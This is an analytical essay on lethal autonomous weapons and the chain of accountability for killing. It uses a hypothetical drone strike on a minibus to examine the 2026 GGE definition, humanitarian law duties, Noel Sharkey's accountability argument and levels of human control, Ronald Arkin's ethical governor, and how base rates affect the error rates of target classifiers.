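# Autonomous weapons and the chain of accountability for killing

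## What these weapons are and who is involved in using them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator carrying out those steps. Diplomats at the United Nations call it a lethal autonomous weapons system, or LAWS. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980 and runs the whole sequence from search to firing without operator input. Phalanx and similar guns mostly shoot at missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning now lets developers build weapons that recognise many more kinds of target in more crowded surroundings, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, mentions growing alarm over their use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

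The argument about accountability starts from the fact that nobody decides on the particular shot. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey and others hold that lethal force requires a clear chain of people who must answer for it, and that these weapons break the chain. Whether they do depends a good deal on the weapon and the attack, so it helps to test the claim on a specific case.

In a hypothetical case, a commander launches a drone to search an area for military trucks for 30 minutes. Before launch, an operator enters the area's boundaries, the time limit and a target profile, which is the set of sensor features that the weapon treats as marking a target. The drone has no radio link, so nobody can watch what its sensors pick up or call it back. During the flight, the software matches a civilian minibus to the profile, and the drone destroys it, killing the people inside. Nobody on the commander's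 side meant to hit a civilian vehicle or saw the minibus before the strike.

### Identify, select, engage

Identifying an object means working out what it is from sensor data. In the example, the software classed a shape on a road as a military truck. Selecting an object means choosing it from everything in the area as the one to attack. Engaging it means using force against it.

Most of the difficulty in defining these weapons lies in what it means to select a target. Sari points out that no authoritative account of this exists, and that the usual working assumption is that autonomous weapons do not set their own list of targets. People do that when they write the profile. In the minibus case, the commander chose a category, trucks, and the drone matched the minibus to it. No person chose the minibus, so it is unclear whether the commander or the drone selected the target. The philosopher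 Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, calls the commander's choice "prior target selection" and treats what happens during the mission as a separate matter. Sari argues that even a genuinely autonomous weapon never selects entirely by itself, so a definition should concentrate on how the work is divided between operator and system. That seems right, and it is more useful for judging the minibus case than an argument over the word "select".

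In an attack on the same trucks with a remotely piloted drone, a crew watches video from the aircraft, concludes that a vehicle is a military truck and fires. The aircraft may fly itself for hours, but people carry out all three functions.

A homing missile is harder to tell apart from an autonomous weapon, because its seeker steers it and the crew may have nothing more to do after launch. But the crew picked the truck before firing. A US Department of Defense directive quoted by Sari calls such a weapon semi-autonomous because, once active, it should engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by the British campaign group Article 36, draws the line by time and place. It deals with attacks in which the people who plan or decide on them do not set the specific times and places at which force will be used.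 The missile crew knows which truck it is about to hit and where that truck is, while the commander in the example knows only that the drone may strike something in the area within half an hour.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets to people, who then decide whether to attack. Because it applies no force itself, Sari explains, it is not an autonomous weapon, and the rules on weapons do not apply to it in the same way. An officer who approves each proposal after looking at it for a few seconds still counts as the person deciding, so the definition alone doesn't indicate how much thought went into a strike.

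Many writers classify weapons by the human's role. *In the loop* means that each attack requires a human act, *on the loop* that a person supervises and can step in, and *out of the loop* that the weapon, once active, selects and engages targets by itself. These labels blur in practice. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, describes a sentry gun that fires at any moving object in its zone. A commander can switch the gun off, which looks like supervision, but the entry still classifies it as out of the loop because it selects and engages targets on its own. The entry adds that a person's ability to monitor such a weapon and react falls far short of the machine's. The drone in the minibus case is clearly out of the loop, since no one could supervise it without a radio link.

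### The definition in paragraph 25

States have worked on a shared definition in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) dates the end of the meeting to the early hours of 5 September, after delegates had stopped the clock to finish. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report is not legally binding, although in November the treaty's members gave themselves two years to develop an instrument,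 according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

Paragraph 25 of the report contains the definition, which the GGE calls a characterisation. Its core changed little over the last year of drafting. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December described a combination of weapons and technological components that can carry out the three functions without intervention by a human operator. The draft of 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, similarly says the system can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operating the system". By the last day, the delegates were working with the words "is capable of".

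In den Bosch explained those words to the delegates a few hours before adoption. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he said the group had understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. He noted that the group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them. The drone in the example would therefore still meet the definition if its manufacturer called it a reconnaissance aircraft with an optional attack mode.

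Most of the late argument concerned subparagraph (a), which sets out what the definition includes and excludes. The definition covers a system when people set only the potential targets or their characteristics, as an operator does with a profile, but not when the system attacks a specific target, or a specific group of targets, that people have determined. Some delegations wanted the exclusion to cover fire-and-forget missiles, and others feared that it would cover far more. At the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh argued that "a specific group of targets" might let a system pick individual targets out of a broad category. It preferred "a group of specific targets", because a human would then have determined each one.

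The chair kept the disputed word order and addressed the worry by interpreting the phrase. He recorded that it refers to a group determined by the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category or class within which the system determines what to attack does not exclude the system from the definition. "Those six trucks parked by the bridge" would therefore be a group, but the drone in the example is a LAWS because "military trucks in this area" is a class.

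The two understandings are hard to reconcile in one case. Suppose that the commander's staff locate those six trucks and assign the same drone to them. The drone is still a LAWS by capability, since it can also search for trucks on its own, but the staff have chosen the group. In den Bosch said that "is capable of" also governs the manner of engagement, which suggests that the drone still counts as a LAWS and that the exclusion is for weapons that can attack only what people have picked. A government could still make some case for the narrower reading, which would exclude the drone here. He also recorded no limit on how long before the strike people may have made their choice, though the trucks could drive away in the meantime and other vehicles could park in their place. Ireland had raised this problem, saying that the operator's assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer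 a system operates and the further it travels.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a civil-society account of the 2025 talks, records an objection to the word "lethal" on the grounds that autonomous weapons can also injure people or destroy objects. The compromise in subparagraph (b) keeps the word in the name, but the definition still covers any system that someone could use without killing. South Korea still wanted lethal force in the opening sentence, and New Zealand and Ireland resisted. In the minibus case, a developer who built the drone to destroy vehicles rather than people has still built a LAWS.

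The chair's statement is good evidence of what the group meant. When he invited comments, only Türkiye spoke, and it did not dispute his reading, though it put on record that it regards the paragraph as descriptive and open to later change. Neither the statement nor the definition creates a duty. The definition only identifies the weapons that the rest of this report covers.

### The legal duties in an attack

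The duties come from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict whether or not the weapons used are autonomous. Three of these duties matter most here.

- Distinction obliges the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
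- Precautions oblige those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

Sari shows that verification has to come before the proportionality judgement, because nobody can weigh civilian harm against the value of a target without first knowing what the target is. With a homing missile, the crew can do both before firing. With the drone in the example, the commander could verify, at most, that military trucks were likely to be in the area and that little else there would match the profile. On Sari's reading, the duty to verify applies to the actual object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it when launching such a drone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) maintains that all three rules presuppose human judgement about the particular context, and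 that the people who plan, decide on or execute an attack must determine whether it is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement.

The passengers' deaths do not by themselves prove that someone broke these rules. The law requires what is feasible, and a careful attacker can still hit the wrong vehicle. Even if the software made a mistake, the question remains whether the commander had good enough grounds to rely on it in that place for that half hour.

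### Kinds of responsibility

"Who was responsible for the minibus?" can mean several different things, and people who disagree about autonomous weapons are sometimes answering different ones.

Asking who is responsible can mean asking what caused the deaths, and a cause need not be at fault. Miller counts volcanoes and robots among the things that bear causal responsibility. Here the drone, the commander's launch and, further back, the engineer's choice of training images all caused the deaths.

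Moral responsibility concerns whom it is fair to blame. Miller restricts it to human beings, who can understand and act on moral reasons. This excludes the machine, and it may also exclude some of the people involved. An engineer who worked carefully and warned of the software's limits might bear no blame, although her work was one of the causes. Critics use the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine causes a wrongful death and no person can fairly be held responsible. Whether such cases exist is disputed.

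Legal liability depends on the consequences a given body of law attaches to an act. A criminal conviction usually requires *mens rea*, a state of mind such as intent or knowledge, and Miller observes that a robot has none. A state may owe compensation even when no individual has committed a crime. People can also deserve moral blame for carelessness that no criminal statute covers.

People are accountable for an act if they must explain it and face any consequences. A commander is accountable if an institution can summon her, demand her reasons, check them against records and sanction her if the reasons are bad. Accountability has still worked if she satisfies the inquiry and goes back to work. She is unaccountable if nobody can question her, even if she is guilty.

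Several people can share any of these. Miller describes a strike by a remotely piloted drone in which a soldier on the ground reports a man laying a bomb, analysts study close-up video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. He treats the killing as a joint action for which they are all morally responsible together, while each also has the duties of their own post. Everyone in his example contributes to a judgement about one man whom they have examined, whereas the people involved in the minibus case had made only earlier judgements about software, areas and types of vehicle. Responsibility therefore takes longer to trace, but this doesn't show that tracing it is impossible.

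### Who is in the chain

A chain of accountability is the set of identifiable people and bodies, from developer to commander to state, who must each answer for their part in an attack. It is wider than a chain of command because it includes people who never received an order, such as a company's engineers. The failures below are possibilities for an investigator to check, not facts of the example.

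| Who | Their part | A failure that would matter in the minibus case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the sensors and software and chooses the training data | Used few images of civilian vehicles that resemble trucks |
| Tester | Measures how often the weapon confuses one object with another, and in what conditions | Tried the drone only on empty ranges |
| Legal reviewer | Checks, before the state adopts the weapon, whether troops can use it lawfully | Accepted an error rate without asking where troops would fly the drone |
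| Approving official | Decides to field the weapon and sets limits on its use | Left out a limit that the testers had recommended |
| Commander | Decides on the attack, the area, the time and the class of target | Chose an area with a busy civilian road |
| Operator | Enters the settings, launches the weapon and supervises it where a link allows | Entered the wrong boundaries |
| State | Trains and equips its forces, owes duties under IHL and must investigate | Never asked why the minibus burned |

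One person may hold two of these posts, and several teams may share a single post. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE already spread duties along most of this line, writing of legal reviews, realistic testing, training for operators and commanders, and a responsible chain of command. It also wrote that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, but an investigator would still have to determine which of the people in the table should answer for the minibus.

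### Questions for a judge of the case

Anyone judging the minibus case, or a real one like it, would need to ask roughly the following questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones.

1. Did a person choose this particular vehicle, or did people choose a class and leave the rest to the weapon?
2. What did the sensors record, why did the software match it to the profile, and how often would it make that error?
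3. What did the developer, the testers, the legal reviewer and the approving official know about that error, and whom did they tell?
4. What did the commander and the operator know at launch about the weapon and about civilians in the area, and could anyone have stopped the attack afterwards?
5. What records survive, and who has the power and the independence to examine them?
6. Did any individual commit a crime, with the state of mind that the crime requires?
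7. Does the state, or the company that made the drone, owe anything to the victims' families?
8. If nobody intended the deaths and nobody committed a crime, is anyone still to blame?
9. Which of these people had a binding duty to act differently, and which had only a recommendation?

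## Noel Sharkey's case for a chain of accountability

Noel Sharkey was a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield when he began writing against armed robots. His article "Robot wars are a reality" appeared in the Guardian in 2007. *Danger, danger*, a 2009 profile of him in Times Higher Education, cites the title as one example of his keenness to catch people's attention. Most armed robots were then remote-controlled, but Sharkey was worried about the next step in US military plans, which was to let robots find and destroy targets without a person deciding on each attack.

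### How the argument developed

Sharkey did not object to remote control itself. In 2002 a Predator drone steered itself into position above a car full of al-Qaida suspects, and pilots 7,000 miles away decided to fire. Sharkey (2008), in *The grim reality of robots at war*, wrote that working with such machines carries only the same ethical responsibilities as a traditional air strike. He thought robots that make their own decisions about killing were different because they are outside the control of the chain of command, cannot reliably tell combatants from non-combatants, and have no quantitative measure for judging whether suffering is disproportionate. He added, almost in passing, that it would be difficult or impossible to allocate responsibility for fatal mishaps.

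In *Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom* (2008), Sharkey reviewed the US military's published plans and discussed the responsibilities of AI researchers who take on military projects. This extended the question of responsibility beyond the commanders who launch weapons to the researchers who help develop them.

Sharkey made accountability a separate argument in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009). He granted that humans make errors and behave unethically, but argued that they can be held accountable afterwards. A robot cannot be punished, and he compared switching one off to switching off his washing machine. Responsibility could instead fall on the manufacturer, programmer, designer, defence department, generals or admirals in charge, or operator. He concluded that it is hard to allocate responsibility among them even for deliberate war crimes.

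Also in 2009, Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) had already asked whom to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity.

In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), Sharkey also warned that security and intelligence forces could misuse automated weapons to extend legally questionable targeted killings, as they could already do with remotely piloted aircraft. He thought that autonomy would worsen the moral disengagement that critics attributed to remote pilots. These concerns apply even when everyone knows who ordered a strike, because those who could hold that person accountable may never do so.

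Sharkey made the full argument two years later in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), where he wrote that "using a weapon without a clear chain of accountability is not a moral option" and called for a total ban on developing autonomous lethal targeting. His later work deals more with what human control should look like. In *Staying in the loop* (2016), he proposed replacing the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons with levels of supervisory control, partly to make it clearer who is responsible.

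### The argument in steps

The part of the 2012 article that concerns accountability runs roughly as follows.

1. Machines cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians, so autonomous weapons will sometimes kill people whom the law protects.
2. Using a weapon is morally acceptable only if there is a clear chain of people who must answer for such deaths.
3. A machine cannot answer for them, because it has no agency.
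4. So many people contribute to what an autonomous weapon does that it is difficult to decide which of them should answer.
5. Autonomous weapons therefore lack a clear chain of accountability.

Conclusion: using them is not morally acceptable.

Sharkey also argues for a ban on the grounds that robots cannot satisfy the legal duties of distinction and proportionality. The accountability argument is best considered separately, because an accurate weapon could still leave nobody to answer for its mistakes, and there could be a commander who plainly should answer for using an inaccurate one.

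### What a perfect sensor would change

Of Sharkey's claims, the one that machines cannot tell combatants from civilians depends most on the technology. He gave three reasons for it in 2012. Sensors could establish that something was a human but not much else. Programmers had no definition of a civilian that they could turn into code, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. And machines lacked the common sense and awareness of the battlefield that soldiers use to work out what people are doing. His example was the Israeli Harpy, which dives on radars whose signals are not in its database of friendly ones but cannot tell whether a radar belongs to an anti-aircraft station or sits on the roof of a school.

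Sharkey's point about sensors is now out of date. According to an early report in Scientific American, computers could not pick a cow out of a barnyard scene, which ordinary image-recognition software now does easily. In 2012 Sharkey still thought that limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances might take up to fifty years. His point about context is stronger. In his 2009 article he mentioned children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead, and recognising every rifle would not be enough to judge either case. He also conceded in that article that with clear uniforms, or better still radio tags, the remaining problems would not be much different from those of conventional bombardment.

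If the drone in the minibus case could classify every vehicle correctly, it would spare the minibus. But it might still destroy a real military truck parked beside a crowded clinic, and somebody should have to explain that too. Sharkey distinguishes an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing a munition that does less damage, and the US military already had software for this. Using that software for an attack near a school with 200 children might mean that 50 died rather than all of them. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack there at all, and he thinks responsible, accountable commanders must make that decision.

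Better sensors would not remove the other causes of wrongful deaths either. An operator could enter the wrong area, or an enemy could tamper with the weapon. In an article for the United Nations Association, Sharkey pointed out that two machines with programs unknown to each other might meet, with unpredictable results for civilians. The accountability argument therefore applies even if machines are good at recognising civilians, as long as some wrongful deaths occur, although the number of deaths affects how urgent it is.

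Better sensors would not make a drone an agent, so they would not weaken the claim that a machine cannot be held accountable for a death. Few people in this debate deny that claim. But it doesn't by itself count against autonomous weapons, because an artillery shell cannot be held accountable either. It rules out blaming the drone but leaves open whether a person can be held accountable instead.

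### Whether too many people are involved

Sharkey thinks it would be unfair to hold the commander who sent the robot on its mission responsible. Other people also contribute, and the fault might lie with whoever programmed the mission, the manufacturer, or the senior staff or policymakers who decided to deploy the robot. Someone could also claim that the robot was damaged.

This shows that blaming the commander automatically would be unfair, though somebody may still be to blame. If investigators in the minibus case found that the testers had warned about civilian vehicles and that an official had dropped the warning, they would have a good idea whom to question. Better records, unlike better sensors, might remove the difficulty of sorting out several people's contributions. Schieman argues in *The Soldier's Share* that shared moral responsibility and command responsibility are enough to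 locate the blame. The philosophical arguments of Sparrow and Andreas Matthias bear on the hard case, in which everybody took reasonable care and the software still erred.

Counting contributors has a more basic problem. A homing missile also has a manufacturer, programmers, a ministry and a chain of command behind it, and Sharkey does not think this makes a pilot's strike unacceptable. But an inquiry can start by asking the missile's crew why they chose that truck. In the minibus case, nobody chose the vehicle, so an inquiry has nobody to ask about it, and each person involved can say that someone else's decision mattered more. Sharkey emphasizes the number of people involved, but his argument seems to depend more on the fact that none of them chose the target.

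In 2009, Noel Sharkey compared mobile robots with an existing munition, the BLU-108, which releases four warheads that use infrared and laser sensors to find hot objects of a certain height. He wrote that it would destroy buses, cars and lorries if someone dropped it on a civilian area, and that its use is lawful only if humans target it accurately. But the BLU-108 reaches 820 feet in every direction, whereas a mobile robot can travel as far as its fuel or battery allows. Sharkey also worried about proposed munitions that would reacquire a moving target, because a truck might overtake a school bus and the weapon might then pursue the bus.

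He also accepted that the law could treat robots confined to a "kill box", a bounded area for attack, like a bombing mission, which is a large concession. A commander who knows what is inside a small area for a short time can answer for attacking it, even if the weapon picks the individual vehicles. The drone in the minibus case has a boundary and a 30-minute limit, so whether its commander can answer for the attack depends largely on how large the area was and how well the commander knew the traffic there.

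### Whether accountability is worth the price

The premise that a weapon needs a clear chain of accountability is a moral claim that no measurement could confirm or refute. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman rejected how critics used it. In a passage that Sharkey quotes, they argued that trials after the event are only one of many ways to make armies obey the law, and that insisting on individual criminal liability could block machines that would reduce harm to civilians.

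Sharkey replied that without accountability to enforce compliance, many more civilian lives could be in danger. Evidence could in principle disprove this prediction. His reply would be much weaker if, year after year, autonomous weapons killed far fewer civilians than soldiers did, even with nobody punished for the remaining deaths. His statement that such a weapon is "not a moral option" sounds like a stronger claim, that people owe the dead an explanation however many are killed. Sharkey does not separate the two ideas. Someone who holds the first should accept some loss of accountability if it saves enough lives, but the second does not require this.

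Anderson and Waxman's point is also a weaker objection to accountability in the broad sense, which does not require prosecution. Requiring a commander to justify an attack to an inquiry would not block a weapon that really was safer.

Other members of ICRAC wanted a ban that did not depend on any of this. In ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed basing it on the dictum that "machines shall not decide to kill", which he thought almost everyone would accept out of revulsion. Sharkey's early position was more conditional. According to Scientific American, he proposed a global ban on autonomous weapons until they could comply with the rules of war.

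### Five levels of control

Saying that a human is "in the loop" does not specify what the human does. An earlier version of Sharkey's scale, published by the Catalan peace institute ICIP, starts from the complaint that "human control" might mean only pressing a button to start an attack, or programming a weapon for a mission. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) distinguishes five levels of human control. The right-hand column below applies them to the minibus.

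| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict | The minibus at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | An operator studies the vehicle, has time to think and can call the attack off |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | The minibus appears in a list of supposed trucks, and the operator examines each |
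| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | The operator sees "military truck" on a screen and approves |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable | The drone attacks unless the operator objects within seconds |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable | The drone attacks, as in the original case |

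At level 1, the ICIP text has a human who "engages with and selects a target", but by 2018 the human "deliberates" about it. The change fits Sharkey's reason for drawing the line between levels 2 and 3, which comes from psychology. He divides human reasoning into fast, automatic processes and slow, deliberate ones. People who reason automatically suppress doubt, invent a story that fits the fragments available, favour what they already believe, and ignore missing evidence. They might see men loading muck rakes onto a truck and conclude that the men were loading rifles. Deliberation can correct such mistakes, but it takes time and attention, and stress easily disrupts it.

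At level 3 the program proposes a target and the operator tends to accept it, a tendency known as automation bias. Sharkey cites an experiment by M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles, in which operators at this level became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. He thinks level 4 is worse, because the operator has even less time and the attack goes ahead if nobody intervenes. That reverses the usual presumption in favour of protecting civilians. He also worries about level 2 if the program ranks its list of targets, since people may simply choose the top one.

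Accountability does not obviously fail at the same point. At level 3, an inquiry can name, summon and punish the operator. She is accountable on paper, but she may be able to say only that the screen showed a truck, which wouldn't show that anyone had judged the target. Sharkey rejects level 3 because of the quality of her decision, and this objection bears on accountability only if the chain requires people who exercised judgement. At level 5, no one decides whether to attack the vehicle, but the commander who launched the drone can still answer for the area, the time and the target profile.

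Sharkey's line also differs from the one states drew in 2026. A weapon at level 3 cannot attack until a person approves, so when it works that way it falls outside the GGE's definition of an autonomous weapon, but Sharkey still rejects it. Anyone who accepts his psychological argument should therefore worry about decision-support systems too.

Sharkey ends with five conditions for meaningful human control. A commander or operator should:

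- have full awareness of the target area when starting a specific attack
- be able to notice and react to changes since the planning
- take an active mental part in the attack
- have enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm
- have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly

The minibus commander could not notice changes or abort the attack because the drone had no radio link. These conditions are demanding. Read strictly, the requirement to be able to abort could also count against some ordinary weapons, such as artillery, because a gun crew can stop firing but cannot recall a shell it has already fired.

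The scale also takes no account of where a weapon operates or what it attacks. A gun that shoots at incoming missiles over open sea could be at the same level as a drone hunting for people in a city. To address this, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules based on a slightly modified version of the five levels. Under these rules, the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its task determine the level of human control that the law should require. This seems a better use of the scale than a single cut-off, though someone still has to write the rules and decide which one applies.

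### Ronald Arkin's alternative

A US Surgeon General's report on the battlefield ethics of soldiers and marines in Iraq disturbed Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2009), he argued that autonomous robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers, though he did not claim they would be perfect. Soldiers sometimes commit crimes out of fear, anger or grief for friends, emotions a robot would not have. A robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can wait until the target is clearer. It might also combine information from more sensors than a soldier could follow, and record abuses by the troops around it.

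His main safeguard was an "ethical governor", software between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon. Programmers would turn the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement into constraints, some forbidding attacks and others requiring them. The robot could fire only if no constraint forbade the attack and at least one required it. The governor would also look for a choice of weapon and aim that reduced civilian harm, and would block the shot if the expected harm was still excessive.

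A second component would change the robot's behaviour after mistakes. Arkin called one version of it guilt. According to Sharkey, it is a single number that rises with each perceived ethical violation, and the machine depends on human input to detect violations. Once the number passes a set maximum, the robot has no lethal actions available and stops firing.

Arkin addressed accountability with a "responsibility advisor". Before a mission, it would present the commander and operator with their responsibilities in using the robot in that setting, and they would have to accept these explicitly before launch. If the governor later blocked the robot from firing, an operator who wanted to override it would have to accept responsibility for that too.

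Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quotes Arkin describing his first steps as very preliminary and saying it is too early to know whether the project will succeed. Among the "daunting problems" Arkin lists is how to turn international law and battlefield ethics into something a machine can use in real time. Arkin later supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, a position close to Sharkey's early call for a ban until robots could comply.

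### What the exchange settles

Sharkey's best objection is that the governor relies on other systems for all its information. He called it a "back-end system" with no sensors of its own and no means of telling a granny in a wheelchair from a tank. In the minibus case, the recognition software would pass on the label "military truck", the rules would permit an attack on military trucks, and the drone would fire. Arkin's team later ran a prototype in simulation, but a simulation can show only that the governor applies its rules correctly to the information it receives. The guilt function would not help the passengers either, because it acts after a violation, and nobody could have reported one to a drone without a radio link.

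Better recognition would weaken this objection, but Sharkey also saw no method in Arkin's design for interpreting how the laws of war apply in a particular context, or for resolving conflicts between laws in a new situation. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) makes a similar point with the example of a soldier who tells a frightened civilian from a threatening combatant by understanding their intentions. Neither criticism proves that no machine could ever make such judgments. Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, but he admitted in a footnote that he could not rule out a surprise.

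He spent much of the 2012 article on Arkin's vocabulary. He argued that words such as "guilt" and "compassion" lead readers to credit a program with abilities it lacks, and that "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name for the guilt function. He compared it to a thermostat in a care home. If a court forces a negligent owner to install one that keeps the residents warm, the court has made the moral decision, and nobody would call the thermostat ethical. That is a fair warning to officials who might buy such a system because of what its parts are called. But it doesn't answer Arkin's central claim, because a reduction in civilian deaths would matter whether or not "humane" was the right word for the robots.

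Arkin had shown that some soldiers behave badly, but, as Sharkey replied, it does not follow that a robot would do better. Sharkey wanted to spend the money on finding out where soldiers' ethical reasoning breaks down, and on better training and monitoring. Settling this point would require comparing the harm done by soldiers and by autonomous weapons on similar missions, and neither man offered that comparison.

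Arkin has a better answer on accountability than Sharkey allows. In his 2012 article, Sharkey criticizes Arkin's governor and guilt function but does not discuss the responsibility advisor, which bears directly on his complaint that it is hard to decide who should be held accountable. An army can settle part of that question in advance. If the commander in the minibus case had accepted responsibility for the area, the time limit and the known error rate, investigators would know where to begin.

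The army could use the commander's signature to protect everyone else. A reply to Sharkey on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre warned that institutions may push soldiers into taking formal responsibility when they are not truly in control. A commander who received a misleading error rate, or who had no real freedom to refuse the mission, would be a convenient person to blame but often the wrong one. Her acceptance of responsibility would mean little unless she had accurate information about the weapon, enough time to consider it and the authority to say no. The developer, the testers and the officials who approved the drone would also have to remain answerable for what they told her.

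## From sensor reading to shot: how targets are chosen and how often the choice is wrong

A commander who accepts responsibility for an autonomous weapon's error rate needs to know what that rate measures. In the minibus case, nobody looked at the vehicle before the drone hit it, but people had already made many of the decisions that led the software to treat it as a truck, some of them years earlier in an office.

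### The steps between sensor and shot

A sensor measures a physical quantity. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists heat, light, movement, shape, velocity, weight, and acoustic or electromagnetic signals. A camera records reflected light, and an infrared camera records heat. A radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, while a weapon such as the Harpy detects the radio waves that other radars send out.

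Suppose the drone in the example carries an infrared camera, and the minibus appears as a warm patch a few dozen pixels wide. Detection software scans the image for patches that stand out from the background. It then reduces the patch to features, which are numbers describing things such as its outline and where it is hottest. Engineers specified these features by hand in older systems, but a neural network derives them from labelled images during training, so engineers influence them mainly by choosing the images.

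The software compares the features with the target profile and calculates a confidence score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold, here 0.80, the software counts the vehicle as a match. The score reflects how closely the image resembles the training images, so 0.83 does not necessarily mean an 83% chance that the vehicle is a truck. A kind of vehicle that the developer left out of training can still score highly. An engagement rule then checks any other conditions for an attack, such as whether the vehicle is inside the boundaries and whether the 30 minutes are up. If all the conditions are met, the drone dives.

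| Step | The minibus | The choice already built in | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Shows up as a warm shape | An infrared camera, which cannot show the colour of the paint | Developer, within the buyer's limits on price and weight |
| Detection | Stands out from the road | How small or faint an object to consider | Developer |
| Features | Becomes a set of numbers | Which vehicles to include in the training images | Developer |
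| Comparison with the profile | Resembles a truck | Which vehicles count as targets, and whether the software has a category for minibuses | Developer, and the operator who enters the profile |
| Confidence score | 0.83 | How to calculate the score, and which images to check it on | Developer and testers |
| Threshold | 0.83 is above 0.80 | How much evidence is enough | Developer, unless an official or commander changes the default |
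| Engagement rule | Inside the area, within the time | The boundaries, the time limit, and whether to hold fire near other objects | Approving official, commander and operator |
| Shot | The drone dives | To launch a drone that nobody can call back | Commander |

Some drones with recognition software do only part of this by themselves. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes machine vision that stores an image of a target and stays locked on as the target moves. If an operator has picked the vehicle, the software only has to track it. The Ukrainian ZIR kit, a module about the size of a bar of soap, also detects targets on its own and can recognise infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think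 tank CSIS. Its maker was also working towards missions in which a drone without communications finds and destroys targets inside a set zone, which is essentially what the drone in the minibus case does.

### A thousand vehicles

Suppose 1,000 vehicles are in the area, of which 20 are military trucks and 980 are civilian. The classifier flags 95% of the trucks, which is 19, and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian vehicles, which is 49. Of its 68 flags, 19 are right, or 28%.

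| Military trucks per 1,000 vehicles | False-alarm rate | Trucks flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 19 | about 5 | about 80% |
| 100 | 5% | 95 | 45 | about 68% |

These numbers are assumed, but even with other numbers, a small error rate on non-targets can produce more false flags than true ones when targets are rare. The classifier in the top row gets 950 of the 1,000 vehicles right, so its manufacturer could truthfully call it 95% accurate, though software that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

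If *p* is the share of vehicles that are trucks, *d* the share of trucks that the classifier flags, and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Before the drone flies, the odds that a given vehicle is a truck are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by *d*/*f*, which is 19 here, giving 19 to 49. For 95% of the flags to be right in the same traffic, the odds would have to reach 19 to 1, which would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

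*Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) describes a well-known error: when people judge a positive result, they often ignore how common the thing is in the population. A known remedy is to count cases instead of using percentages, as above. The same problem arises in computer security, where an alarm has to pick out a few attacks from a great deal of harmless traffic. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) of the US Army Research Laboratory complained that two decades after a paper warned about the problem, it was still not clearly understood how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

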